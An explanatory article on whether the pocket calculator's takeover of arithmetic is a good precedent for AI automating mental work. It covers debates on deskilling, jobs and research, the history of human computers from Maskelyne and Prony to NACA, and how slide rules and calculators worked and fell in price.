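# The pocket calculator as a precedent for automating mental work by AI

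## What the calculator comparison claims

The calculator comparison is an argument about artificial intelligence (AI) based on a historical precedent. In the 1970s the pocket calculator took over arithmetic, a skill that schools had drilled into children for generations and that many professionals used every day. Some writers use that episode to predict what will happen as AI takes over other mental work, such as writing, programming and mathematical reasoning, but they draw opposite lessons from it.

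In *The Calculator Transition* (August 2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow tells a story that fits both readings. At the end of the 1970s, when everyone in his high school had a calculator, Fortnow took his father's slide rule into a chemistry exam for fun. A slide rule is a ruler with sliding scales. The user multiplies by lining up two lengths and reads the answer off by eye. Fortnow's father had told him that engineers in the 1950s measured their skill by how many digits they could get. Fortnow could not get many. His errors grew with each calculation until his numbers were far off, and he worked so slowly that he did not finish. The teacher took pity and gave him credit because he had the formulas right.

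Fortnow writes that using a slide rule is now a lost art, that nobody suggests going back, and that "Civilization survived." But the slide rule and the calculator handled only the routine arithmetic, and the teacher was grading chemistry. Fortnow ends the post by saying that AI can now do the chemistry and asking what is left after that.

Before that last question, Fortnow's story follows an argument that many people make about AI:

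1. A machine took over calculation, a mental task that people had needed years to master.
2. People lost the skill, or much of it.
3. They moved on to harder and more interesting work.
4. AI is now taking over other skilled mental tasks, so the same will happen again.

The AI in step 4 is usually a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text that answers requests in ordinary language, program code or mathematics. A student who typed Fortnow's exam into one would get the formulas, the numbers and an explanation of each step.

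Few people spell out all four steps. The historian Bronwen Everill, in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math* (2025), describes advocates of classroom AI who mention the old panic over calculators mainly to make present worries look silly. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), rejects the comparison but grants that it may be reassuring. Part of the reassurance comes from treating the effects on people's skills, their jobs and research as one, although each can go well or badly without the others. A firm can dismiss its adding clerks even though they still add perfectly, and mathematicians can solve new problems by machine in a country where school leavers no longer learn long division.

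### Skills

Steve Jones, who writes about databases, received an email offering an interview with someone who thinks the panic about AI is overblown. Its subject line was "Nobody forgot how to do maths when calculators showed up". Anyone who uses that slogan is denying step 2. Jones answered in *Nobody Forgot Math With Calculators* (2026) that he had not forgotten mathematics but was worse at it. He studied calculus for years, but when he scores volleyball players each autumn, he still struggles with sums such as 16 divided by 7 until a few weeks of practice bring the ratios back. In *Spare Capacity*, Adam Kotsko answers the stock retort "People said the same thing about the calculator!" by agreeing that they did, and adds that as far as he can tell they were right about mental arithmetic. Both men are reporting impressions, not measurements.

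Their complaint does not apply to a more careful form of the skills claim, in which people did lose something but the loss did not matter. The fullest statement of it is *No, AI won't deskill students* (June 2026), by Carlo Ludovico Cordasco, an academic at Sheffield. The University of Chicago had just announced that it would give all its students and staff access to Claude, Anthropic's large language model. Cordasco was partly answering Eric Schliesser, who had called the announcement a cynical branding ploy on the blog Crooked Timber (2026). Cordasco concedes that hardly anyone can now do long division on paper with much confidence. He refuses to call this deskilling, because people lost the ability after they stopped needing it. He adds that the calculator also freed attention for harder mathematics and for much outside mathematics.

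Cordasco then builds a dilemma about any task a student might hand to an AI system. If the system does the task badly, the student still needs the skill, and teachers who mark down bad work will push the student to learn it. If the system does the task reliably well, the student no longer needs the skill and loses nothing by lacking it. He sees one dangerous case between the two, in which a student still needs the skill but fluent, empty answers pass, and the student finds out too late. He blames the marking for this, since students could always cram and copy. He also makes exceptions for habits that form best early in life and for jobs such as flying an aircraft, where the machine may fail and leave no time to learn. The dilemma therefore assumes that examiners can tell when a student lacks a skill that matters.

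Cordasco's student is doing what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to an outside aid. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, give the everyday example of setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Writing down a carried digit is another example. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish the skills that people may offload from the basic abilities underneath. Arithmetic is a skill, acquired by practice. Working memory, the capacity to hold a few things in mind at once, is a basic ability that serves many skills. People can become worse at sums without becoming worse at thinking in general. But Cash and colleagues expect that learners who offload the practice itself will almost certainly learn the skill less well.

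A population can lose a skill in two ways. People can forget it, as Jones did when he let his mental division weaken through disuse, or they can fail to learn it. A child who uses a calculator from the first lesson and never masters long division has lost no skill, but the population has fewer people who can do it. Medical writers call the first deskilling and the second never-skilling, terms that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits to Berzin and Topol. The difference affects recovery. Jones regained his sense of ratios in a few weeks because he had years of practice to draw on, and he suspects that people without those years are worse off.

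Cordasco holds that people must keep checking skill, the ability to notice that a tool's answer is wrong, whatever happens to their other skills. He argues that judging work and producing it are separate abilities. For example, an editor who could never write a novel can still say what is wrong with one. In his view, producing work is only one way to learn to judge it, and teachers can train judgement directly.

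LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested a small part of this by programming an on-screen calculator to give false answers. In one problem, students had to work out the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. Of the 94 students who used it for that problem, only 20 repeated the calculation or overrode the result. On a harder division problem, 8 of 109 did so. When the researchers made the errors much larger, giving the grandmother's age as 114, still only 53 of 87 students reacted. Students who scored higher on a numeracy test were more likely to catch the errors, although they used the calculator just as often as the others.

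The experiment does not show that calculators caused the lapse, since nobody could find a comparison group of students who had grown up without them. It fits Cordasco's view in one respect, because the numeracy test mostly measured understanding rather than speed at hand calculation. The experiment was not designed to show how students gain that understanding if they seldom calculate.

The same paper gives an example of an effect size, which researchers use to compare results from different tests. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. In the last of three experiments, LaCour and colleagues offered students a chance to win a gift card for doing well. Those students averaged 16.63 on the numeracy questions, against 14.44 for students in the earlier experiments, and the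 standard deviation was about 4.5 in both groups. The gap of 2.19 points is therefore an effect size of 0.48. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the higher group did better than roughly two thirds of the lower group. An effect size doesn't show what caused the gap. The researchers attributed it to the gift card, but they had not randomly assigned students between the experiments, so the groups may have differed from the start.

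### Jobs

The best-known version of the jobs claim comes from David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, who wrote in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) that "AI is a tool, like a calculator or a chainsaw". He argues that tools generally extend expertise instead of replacing it. For example, a nail gun saves a roofer a lot of time but can easily injure a hobbyist. Autor presents this as a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast.

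A bolder version appeared around 2018 in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future*. In the 1960s the US space agency NASA still employed human computers, who did calculations by hand or with a desk machine. The essayist writes that NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists now far outnumber them, so jobs "multiplied" as machines improved. The essay gives no numbers for either group, and it compares two different sets of people at a single agency. It also doesn't show whether the human computers themselves got the new jobs.

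Economists make such claims testable by splitting jobs into tasks. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defines a routine task as one that a machine can do by following explicit rules. Adding a column of figures is routine, and so is long division, even though children find it hard, because somebody can state every step in advance. Reading a scrawled cheque was not routine in 2003, since nobody could write down the rules that human readers follow. Large language models complicate this distinction, because they learn from examples and do not need a programmer to state the steps.

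A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine may take over some of them and leave the rest to people. Autor and colleagues observed that cash machines had taken over much of the bank teller's work but could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. Jeff Strohl, a director at Georgetown University and a former general contractor, makes the same point about plumbers, who also need skills in carpentry, electrical work and estimating, as well as tact with clients. He cites research by Arntz and colleagues, who found that earlier studies had greatly exaggerated the risk of automation by looking only at each occupation's main task.

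A tool is a substitute for a worker when it does a task in the worker's place, as a cash machine does when it counts out notes. It is a complement when it makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable, as a good search of past cases does for a lawyer preparing an argument. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) point out in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that a substitute that works alone must be nearly flawless, whereas a complement such as a stethoscope can be fallible and still help a doctor.

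The same device can be a substitute for some people and a complement for others: a calculator replaces a clerk hired to add, but speeds up an engineer who needs the sums. The jobs claim may therefore be true for the engineer, and even for total employment, but false for the clerk. Autor holds that computers before AI benefited professionals while automating away many clerical and production jobs, so the "they" who moved on to harder work in step 3 need not be the people who lost the old work.

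### Research

Cordasco's remark about freed attention is partly a claim about research: people who no longer do arithmetic by hand can think about deeper mathematics. The Scientific American essayist argues instead that each increase in computing power brings another class of problems within reach, and that people are needed to devise the methods for tackling them. Extra free time would do little to help a mathematician check whether a pattern holds for the first ten million whole numbers, because no lifetime is long enough to do it by hand, but fast calculation makes the question worth asking.

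In both accounts, the machine does the calculation while a person chooses the problem and interprets the result. That was a natural assumption around 2018, when the essayist's examples of impressive AI were programs that played chess and Go. Fortnow's closing question casts doubt on this assumption, because choosing the right formula was the part of the exam he still had to do himself when he used a slide rule or calculator.

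### When a precedent is a good guide

Arguments from precedent are arguments by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the form as follows: two cases are alike in known respects, one has a further feature, and so the other probably has it too. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued in this way that other planets might have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis, and in several cases have moons. These likenesses were real but gave his conclusion very little support, and adding more of the same kind would hardly have helped.

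According to the philosopher Mary Hesse, the features that the two cases share should be the ones that caused the outcome, and the cases should not differ in anything essential to that cause. Under other common guidelines, a modest conclusion such as "some skills will become safe to drop" needs less support from history than a sweeping one such as "no occupation will shrink", and several independent precedents count for more than one. For that reason, Hardcore Software's *From Typewriters to Transformers* lists typewriters and word processors beside calculators. It grants that users of each new tool lost some of the fundamentals, but says they could do far more than the people before them.

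Applying Hesse's test means asking why the calculator turned out as it did, and the writers above imply different causes. Fortnow's exam suggests that arithmetic was safe to hand over because students still did the chemistry, a condition that no longer holds if a language model can do the chemistry too. The Scientific American essayist believes that people asked more questions because answers became easier to get, and if so, the same could happen with AI. Everill gives some of the credit to Texas Instruments, which worked with teachers and deliberately limited its classroom calculators. On her account, the outcome depended on choices made by companies and schools, and the makers of AI systems would have to make similar ones.

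## When calculation was a job, from the 1750s to the 1960s

Calculation was a paid occupation for about two centuries before anyone could buy a pocket calculator. Until the middle of the twentieth century, the word "computer" meant a person. Observatories, navies, insurance companies and armies employed human computers. These workers had the most at stake in whether people moved on to harder work once machines could do arithmetic.

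### Why there was so much arithmetic

Navigators needed arithmetic to find their longitude, their position east or west. The Earth turns 15 degrees every hour, so a navigator who knows both the local time and the time at Greenwich can work out the longitude from the difference. In the eighteenth century few ships could afford a clock that kept Greenwich time at sea. But the Moon moves steadily against the stars, so a navigator could work out Greenwich time by measuring the Moon's angle from the Sun or a star. Royal Museums Greenwich, in *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne … help solve the longitude problem?*, describes a trial of this method on a voyage to St Helena in 1761. The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne got the longitude to within 1½ degrees, while the usual estimate from speed and heading could be 10 degrees out. The method took about four hours of calculation, according to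 Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*. Tables that gave the Moon's position in advance cut this to 30 minutes, but somebody had to calculate a new set for every year.

Astronomers also had to correct their raw observations before they could use them. John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, called this work "labour harder than thrashing" (quoted by the historian of science Lorraine Daston in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, 2017). Surveyors measured one side of a triangle and its angles and then calculated the other sides, which meant repeatedly multiplying long decimals.

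The Scottish mathematician John Napier made those multiplications bearable by inventing logarithms. The logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get that number, so the logarithm of 100, or 10², is 2 and the logarithm of 1,000, or 10³, is 3. Multiplying 100 by 1,000 gives 100,000, or 10⁵, whose logarithm is 5, the sum of 2 and 3. The same rule holds for numbers that are not whole powers of ten. The logarithms of 2 and 3 are about 0.30103 and 0.47712, and their sum, 0.77815, is the logarithm of 6. To multiply two seven-digit numbers, a person with a printed table looks up their logarithms, adds them, and finds the number whose logarithm is the sum. Division works the same way, with subtraction instead of addition.

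Peaucelle (2012) describes such tables as a way of reusing calculations that other people had already done. The tables were a form of cognitive offloading long before electronics, and the few people who made them did most of the heavy arithmetic.

### A comet and an almanac

*The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age* (Grier, 2001) begins its history of the occupation with a calculation too long for one person, the orbit of Halley's comet. Edmond Halley expected the comet to return, but Jupiter and Saturn pull it off course, and he never found a formula for their effect. In the summer of 1758 the French mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut recruited the astronomer Joseph-Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, a clockmaker's wife. They worked at a table in the Luxembourg Palace for nearly five months, tracing the comet's orbit in small steps. Lalande and Lepaute calculated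 the positions of Jupiter and Saturn while Clairaut calculated the comet's.

Clairaut announced that the comet would pass closest to the Sun on 13 April 1759. He was wrong by 31 days, but his prediction was about ten times as accurate as Halley's, according to a New Atlantis review of Grier's book *When Computers Were Human*. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert dismissed Clairaut's work as "more laborious than deep". Grier thinks the accuracy mattered less than the discovery that several people could work on separate pieces of a long calculation at the same time.

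Maskelyne turned that discovery into regular employment. He became Astronomer Royal in 1765 and started the *Nautical Almanac*, the yearly book of tables that navigators needed for the Moon method. His human computers worked at home across Britain, following written instructions on printed forms. Two of them calculated the same month independently, and a "comparer" looked for disagreements. The two might live hundreds of miles apart, so they had little chance to copy. Maskelyne recorded the pairs in his *Diary of 'Nautical Almanac' work* to avoid matching the same two people twice in a year. He also lent the computers reference books they could not afford.

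The pay could be good. A computer earned £70 per almanac in 1767 and £225 by the time of the Napoleonic Wars, although inflation accounts for much of the rise. At the later rate, Mary Edwards, who computed whole almanacs from home, made nearly £24 a year more than a newly promoted naval captain. But demand for tables was limited, and computers could run out of work even without competition from machines. By 1793 they had worked so efficiently that the almanac was ten years ahead, and the Board of Longitude, which paid for it, stopped the work for more than four years. Edwards received £34 in compensation.

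*Mary Edwards* (Croarken, 2003) reports that the *Nautical Almanac* employed 35 computers between 1765 and 1811, and that Edwards was the only woman among them. That count is probably too low. Edwards did nearly all the work that Maskelyne credited to her husband John from 1773 until his death in 1784, and her daughters later helped her. Other wives and children may also have worked under someone else's name. In the early 1830s the government moved the work to a London office in the civil service, which did not admit women, so Edwards's daughter Eliza lost the occupation her mother had passed on to her.

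### De Prony's logarithm factory

Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer, went much further in dividing the work. In 1791 he became head of the Cadastre, the French land survey office. The revolutionary government wanted to divide the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, to match the new metric system, and this made the old trigonometric tables useless. The government asked Prony for replacements on a scale nobody had attempted, including the logarithms of every whole number up to 200,000. In a speech of 1824, *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalled opening Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop at the chapter on pin-making, which explained how ten workers who each did a few steps could make far more pins than ten who each did everything. Prony decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

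He set up three grades of worker. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight planners, who knew some higher mathematics, turned the formulas into starting numbers. The rest, the adders, needed only to add, subtract and write legibly.

The planners' work was hard. They could get the logarithm of 102 by adding those of its factors 2, 3 and 17, but 103 is prime, so they needed a formula. It takes the average of the logarithms of the two neighbouring numbers and adds a small correction. For 103, the neighbours' logarithms are 2.008600 and 2.017033, which average 2.012817. The main part of the correction is 0.434294 divided by 2 × 103² − 1, or about 0.000020. The total, 2.012837, is right to six decimal places, but the planners worked to 19.

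The adders used the method of differences. It is easiest to see with a simple formula, x² + x + 41, on which the English mathematician Charles Babbage later tried out a calculating machine:

| x | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | | |

Each first difference is the gap between one value and the next, and each second difference is the gap between one first difference and the next. The second difference is always 2, so an adder who has never seen the formula can extend the table indefinitely. Adding 2 to the latest first difference, 8, gives 10, and adding 10 to the latest value, 61, gives 71. The formula gives the same answer, since 5² + 5 + 41 is 71. The next values are 83 and 97. The adder needs only the top row, 41, 2 and 2, to produce the whole table.

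The Computer History Museum's *How it Works* explains that the same method works for any polynomial, a formula built from powers of x, although higher powers need more columns of differences. The logarithm is not a polynomial, so its differences never become exactly constant, but over a short stretch the higher differences change so little that they can be treated as constant. The planners therefore gave the adders a fresh top row, with several columns of differences, for every 200 numbers.

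The adders had to be very exact, because in the table above a mistake of 1 in the second difference at the top would make the value wrong by 45 after ten rows and by 19,900 after two hundred. They did every calculation twice, and Prony reported that each of them did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. Their task was fully routine, because somebody else had stated the steps.

Most later accounts rely on Prony's speech, but parts of it do not match the archives. Denis Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, compared it with the payrolls and the manuscripts. In 1824 Prony claimed 70 or 80 adders, and a few years later he claimed 150 to 200 computers. Roegel thinks there were never more than 20 or 25. The project needed about 400,000 values, each calculated twice. At 100 values a day per person, 16 people could finish the work in 500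 days.

Roegel suspects that only two or three of the adders were hairdressers whose aristocratic customers had fled or gone to the guillotine. Many histories also describe the adders in general this way, a story Roegel traces to a friend of Prony's. Not all the adders were badly paid. The payroll for autumn 1794 puts five probable adders in the same pay class as Charles Haros and José María de Lanz, who worked on the formulas. That class earned at least 3,200 livres a year, when Prony earned 6,000.

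The tables were complete by about 1796, but they never reached the public. The printer had set more than 500 pages in type when the collapse of the French paper currency ruined the contract. Other table-makers used the manuscripts to check their own work, though.

In 1822 Babbage proposed a machine, the Difference Engine, to replace the adders in Prony's project, and estimated that it would cut the workforce from 96 to 12. He never finished a full version. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), he drew a general lesson from the project: dividing mental work lets an employer buy exactly as much skill as each step needs, instead of paying an accomplished mathematician to add.

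### How calculation lost its standing

Daston asks why, of the three basic skills of literate societies for thousands of years (reading, writing and calculation), only calculation stopped counting as an intellectual activity. She dates the decline to roughly 1800 to 1970 and traces its beginning to Prony's workshop, where the most complicated device was a quill pen. Prony wrote that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with the most limited intelligence, who led an "automatic" existence. He and Babbage called the work mechanical because of the people who did it. Babbage then reasoned that if people who hardly thought could add so reliably, a machine could add too. In her account, calculation lost its standing first, which made a calculating machine easier to imagine.

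Her other main evidence concerns people who could do enormous sums in their heads. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, admirers of the great mathematicians Euler, Gauss and Ampère told stories of their mental arithmetic as early signs of genius. In the 1890s, when such talents had become variety-stage entertainment, the French psychologist Alfred Binet tested two calculating prodigies and found them remarkable mainly for memory and attention. One of them lost to a cashier from the Bon Marché department store at multiplying small numbers.

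The prodigies are weak evidence about when mental arithmetic began to lose its value. Insurance companies had been buying mechanical calculators since the 1870s, and Daston herself says the spread of machines lowered the value of mental arithmetic. Her claim that the decline began before the machines rests mostly on what Prony and Babbage wrote, and Prony was not a reliable witness about his own staff.

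At the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, calculating by hand did not always carry the stigma. Edwin Dunkin started there as a computer in 1838, aged 17, working from eight in the morning until eight at night. He and the other boys also helped to observe the sky at night, and he later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. Daston cites his career as evidence that computing had "not yet become 'mechanical'" everywhere. The decline in its status seems to have been uneven, and to have depended on how far an employer divided the work. Still, if she is broadly right, educated people had stopped admiring the skill long before the pocket calculator took it over, which may be one reason so few of them missed it.

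### Desk machines and tired operators

Reliable machines arrived slowly. In 1820 Thomas de Colmar invented the Arithmometer, the first calculating machine to sell in any numbers, but only 500 sold between 1821 and 1865. Around 1930 the *Nautical Almanac* office began to use adding machines and a Hollerith machine, which read numbers from punched cards. Leslie Comrie, who pushed for the change, estimated that using the Hollerith to produce one table of the Moon's positions would cost £607 in the first year, against £500 with the old method. Staff would have to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards.

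The savings came later, much of them from wages. The office had been sending work out to retired staff, clergymen and teachers, whom Comrie called "old-time highly-paid computers who knew nothing but logarithms". The machines took work away from these people, and some of it went to unmarried women, who were paid less and worked under supervision because the expensive machines could not leave the building. Overall, the new methods were at least 20 per cent cheaper.

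They also created work for the supervisors. Before, Comrie could tell one man to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive the finished table four or five months later. Afterwards he had to split the job among six or seven people and write 100 to 120 sets of instructions. This preparation took 20 to 30 per cent of the total effort. Prony's planners had done the same kind of work, breaking a formula into steps that others could follow, and Daston sees this work as a rehearsal for computer programming.

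Inventors had promised since the seventeenth century that calculating machines would relieve mental strain, but Daston found that the machines moved the strain to other people. French psychologists who studied railway machine operators in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each calculation. An operator's fingers could learn the movements, but she had to keep checking the machine, the names on the paper and the figures, and could not let her mind wander as a typist might. Even the railway's efficiency-minded head of accounting thought that six and a half hours a day was the most anyone could punch cards, and only for fourteen days in a row each month. These accounts come from managers and psychologists, and the operators' own descriptions are largely missing.

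### Who worked in the computing rooms

Observatories learned early that women would do the work for less. In *An interview with Lorraine Daston*, Daston told Gross that astronomers at Oxford and Harvard wrote to each other about hiring the first women with degrees at half of men's wages. Edward Pickering, director of the Harvard Observatory, began to hire young women in 1876. *Edwardian Women in STEM*, a post on the popular history blog Edwardian Promenade, gives the pay as 30 to 35 cents an hour for about seven hours a day, six days a week, or roughly $13 to $15 a week.

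Henrietta Leavitt, one of the Harvard computers, compared photographic plates of stars whose brightness rises and falls. She noticed that the brighter ones pulse more slowly, which gave astronomers a way to measure distances beyond our galaxy. She received no promotion and no freedom to pursue the discovery, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Before computers, there were these humans*.

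Armies in the First World War needed human computers to calculate the paths of shells. The US Army's first female computer, Elizabeth Webb Wilson, had won her university's mathematics prize. After the war she could not find another computing job and became a school mathematics teacher. Many of the men who had computed at the army's Aberdeen Proving Ground became leading American mathematicians. By the 1940s some scientists measured computing work in "girl-years".

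The Mathematical Tables Project, by contrast, was a US government relief scheme in the Depression. Its rules required methods that employed as many people as possible and limited women to 20 per cent of the staff. Few workers had finished high school, and many were ill or malnourished. Gertrude Blanch, a mathematician with a doctorate who could not find a university post, designed calculations with built-in checks for errors, much like those in double-entry bookkeeping. She also ran lunchtime classes that took volunteers from elementary arithmetic to calculus and beyond. In 1940 the project still had more than 300 human computers, half of them working with pencil and paper, and it eventually produced 28 volumes of tables that physicists valued.

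The best-known computing rooms belonged to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US agency for aircraft research that became part of NASA in 1958. In 1935 its Langley laboratory in Virginia set up a group of women computers, who turned engineers' wind-tunnel readings into usable figures. From 1943 it also hired Black women and put them in a segregated office. Margot Lee Shetterly's book *Hidden Figures* (2016) made several of them famous.

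### Where the human computers went

People kept pace with machines for longer than one might expect, because a punched-card machine could take days to set up. During the Second World War, the physicist Richard Feynman arranged a contest at Los Alamos, where scientists were building the atomic bomb. A team of human computers and a set of punched-card machines did the same calculation. The people kept up for two days, but on the third they tired and the machines pulled ahead.

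Electronic computers replaced human computers. Grier dates the decline of the occupation to about 1952, when two of the largest American computing groups finished building their own electronic machines. The human computers in those groups then took other jobs, such as operating the machines or checking programs by recalculating the results.

Some had made the move earlier. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania were building the electronic computer ENIAC to calculate shell trajectories, and Adele Goldstine trained a team of women to work with it. After the war, people in these jobs were called "operators" and "programmers". At Langley, Dorothy Vaughan, who had led the segregated computing office, learned the programming language Fortran and taught it to her colleagues. Katherine Johnson checked the electronic computer's figures by hand before John Glenn orbited the Earth in 1962. Veterans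 of the Mathematical Tables Project edited the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, which was among the best-selling scientific books for decades.

These careers support the calculator argument. The Scientific American essay that counted NASA's programmers as successors to its human computers was right about at least some individuals. But Grier's short history gives no figures for how many became programmers, became machine operators or left paid work. Most human computers left no account of their lives, and those whose later careers historians can follow tend to be the ones who did well. Vaughan, Johnson and Dunkin are much easier to trace than the hundreds of people who added columns in pencil for the Mathematical Tables Project.

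## From the slide rule to the pocket calculator: which skills disappeared

Few people still worked as human computers by the 1960s, but engineers, chemists, surveyors and shopkeepers did their own arithmetic with pencil and paper, printed tables or a slide rule. Pocket calculators took over most of that work within about five years. People who use the calculator argument usually have these workers in mind, because they kept their jobs and changed only their tools. Whether they lost skills they needed depends on which skills the old tools required.

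### How a slide rule multiplies

Napier's tables let people multiply by adding logarithms, and a slide rule lets them multiply by adding lengths. Its two main scales run from 1 to 10, and each number's distance from the left end is proportional to its logarithm. On a scale 25 centimetres long, 2 is at 7.5 cm and 3 is at 11.9 cm, and the numbers get closer together towards the right.

To multiply 2.3 by 34, the user ignores the decimal point and treats 34 as 3.4. The mark for 2.3 is 9.04 cm along the fixed scale. The user moves the sliding scale until its 1 is over that mark, then finds 3.4 on the sliding scale, another 13.29 cm to the right. The two lengths add up to 22.33 cm, and the number at that point on the fixed scale is 7.82.

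The true answer is 78.2, but the rule gives only the digits 782. The same setting serves for 23 × 340, which is 7,820, and for 0.23 × 0.34, which is 0.0782, so the user has to place the decimal point by estimating that the answer is near 2 × 35, or 70. Sometimes the user also has to keep track of a power of ten. For 4 × 5, the two lengths add up to 32.5 cm, which is off the end of the scale. The user then lines up the right-hand end of the slide instead, reads 2 one full scale length further back, and has to know that it means 20.

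Placing the decimal point took more work in longer problems such as 0.047 × 6,120 ÷ 0.0083. The slide rule gives only the digits 347. The user rounds the numbers, multiplies 0.05 by 6,000 to get 300, and divides 300 by 0.008 to get 37,500, so the answer must be about 34,700. Slide rule users therefore did a second, rougher calculation alongside every calculation on the rule, either mentally or in the margin.

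The slide rule was also imprecise. On a 25 cm scale, misreading a position by a quarter of a millimetre changes the answer by about 0.23 per cent, and five such errors in the same direction add up to more than 1 per cent. That is why Fortnow's numbers drifted during the chemistry exam, and why engineers of his father's generation could take pride in an extra digit. Without reading positions more accurately, an engineer would need a rule ten times as long to get that digit.

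### From $240 to pocket money

Before 1970, electronic calculators were bulky office machines. According to Invention & Technology's *How The Computer Got Into Your Pocket*, the first all-transistor desktop model, which Sharp introduced in 1964, weighed 55 pounds and cost $2,500, and most engineers kept using slide rules. In 1965 Patrick Haggerty, the president of Texas Instruments, wanted a product that would create a market for the company's integrated circuits, in which many electronic components share one chip. He asked the engineer Jack Kilby for a calculator that would fit in a coat pocket and sell for less than $100.

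Kilby's team had a working prototype by the end of 1966. It weighed 45 ounces (about 1.3 kg) and printed its answers on a paper strip. Its circuits relied largely on addition. The machine multiplied by repeated addition and divided by repeated subtraction, the same kind of work Prony had given his adders. But nobody could yet make such complicated chips cheaply and reliably.

Bowmar, a small American electronics firm, released its 901B pocket calculator at $240 in autumn 1971, although IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame* notes that some sources date it to 1972. *A Craving for Calculation* (2024), a history of the early calculator trade, describes the first buyers as business people: builders estimating areas and prices, bankers working out interest, and small shop owners adding up invoices. Large corporations already did such work on computers.

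At first, calculators with only the four basic operations complemented the slide rule instead of replacing it, since an ordinary slide rule cannot add or subtract. In 1973 the German slide-rule maker Faber-Castell sold the two as one device, with a calculator on the front and a slide rule on the back.

The slide rule's substitute was the HP-35, which Hewlett-Packard introduced in 1972 for $395. It had keys for logarithms, powers and trigonometric functions, and it fitted in a shirt pocket. A market research firm had told the company the calculator was too expensive to sell. Co-founder Bill Hewlett went ahead anyway, expecting to break even at 10,000 sales in the first year, and the company sold 100,000, according to HPE's *HP-35 Handheld Scientific Calculator*. The HP-35 gave answers to ten digits. It also worked out the decimal point or power of ten by itself, according to *Invention & Technology*.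 Makers of rival machines advertised automatic placing of the decimal point.

Manufacturers' records suggest that the slide rule took longer to become obsolete than the one year given in that entry. The International Slide Rule Museum's *Electronic Slide Rule Calculators (1972-1979)* reports that some students sold their cars to buy an HP-35, but that about 90 per cent of people could not afford such a machine, so the slide rule lasted another four years. On 13 June 1976 Texas Instruments introduced the TI-30, a scientific calculator, for $24.95, less than the price of a comparable slide rule. Keuffel & Esser, the largest American maker, produced its last slide rule on 11 July and gave it to the Smithsonian Institution. Pickett stopped in August. Following the Rules' *Years 1970-1979* lists other closures from 1972 onwards, ending with the German firms Aristo and Nestler by 1978. The TI-30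 can hardly have caused closures that came only weeks later, but calculator prices had been falling for years.

The simplest models fell in price even faster. They cost about $100 at the end of 1972 and as little as $17 by Christmas 1974, when one American in ten owned a calculator. TIME put sales for 1974 at about 12 million. Accounts of the price in 1976 vary from "under $20" in Invention & Technology to "only a few dollars" in Hackaday's *The Flight That Made the Calculator and Changed the World* (2017). *A Craving for Calculation* attributes the rapid fall to the product's simplicity. Even the first models did everything most buyers wanted, so manufacturers used each improvement in chips to lower the price. The price war also drove Bowmar, for a few years the world's largest seller of calculators, into bankruptcy in 1976. It depended on other firms, including Texas Instruments, for its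 chips.

### The long fall in the cost of calculation

Calculation had been getting cheaper for a century before that. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) measured the fall in cost by comparing machines with a person calculating by hand. One unit is roughly what a person can do in one second if they take 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. A million units therefore take a million seconds, or 278 hours, by hand. The table gives the typical cost of a million units in several periods, in 2006 dollars, and how long a person would have had to work to earn that amount.

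| Period | Cost of a million units | Equivalent working time |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $458 | 278 hours |
| Late 19th century | $146 | 53 hours |
| 1900–1939 | $92 | 31 hours |
| 1940s | $26 | 3 hours |
| 1960s | 3.4 cents | 10 seconds |
| 1970s | 0.06 cents | 0.14 seconds |

By the 1970s calculation cost about 770,000 times less than it did by hand, and nearly all of the fall had come after 1944, where Nordhaus places the break in the trend. Until around then a skilled person could keep up with the machines fairly well. In 1909 Burroughs, which sold adding machines, reported that a clerk earning eight dollars a week needed nine minutes to add a list by hand and one and a half minutes with its machine. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan, averaging 75 seconds on the additions against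 120.

Nordhaus warns that the figures from before 1945 are rough, since some estimates for the same machine differ by a factor of three. The later figures describe the typical machine of each decade, usually a program-controlled computer. A pocket calculator user still had to press a key for every digit, as the Burroughs clerk did, so the time saved was probably much closer to sixfold than to 770,000-fold.

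The cost kept falling after the 1970s, and Coyle and Hampton (2023) found in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. But Nordhaus cautions that people did not become better off at the same rate, because the value of an extra calculation probably fell along with its price. The pocket calculator fits that description, since many households bought one as a fad. In 1975 alone, publishers brought out eight general books on what to do with it, including *How to Entertain with Your Pocket Calculator*.

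### What went out of use

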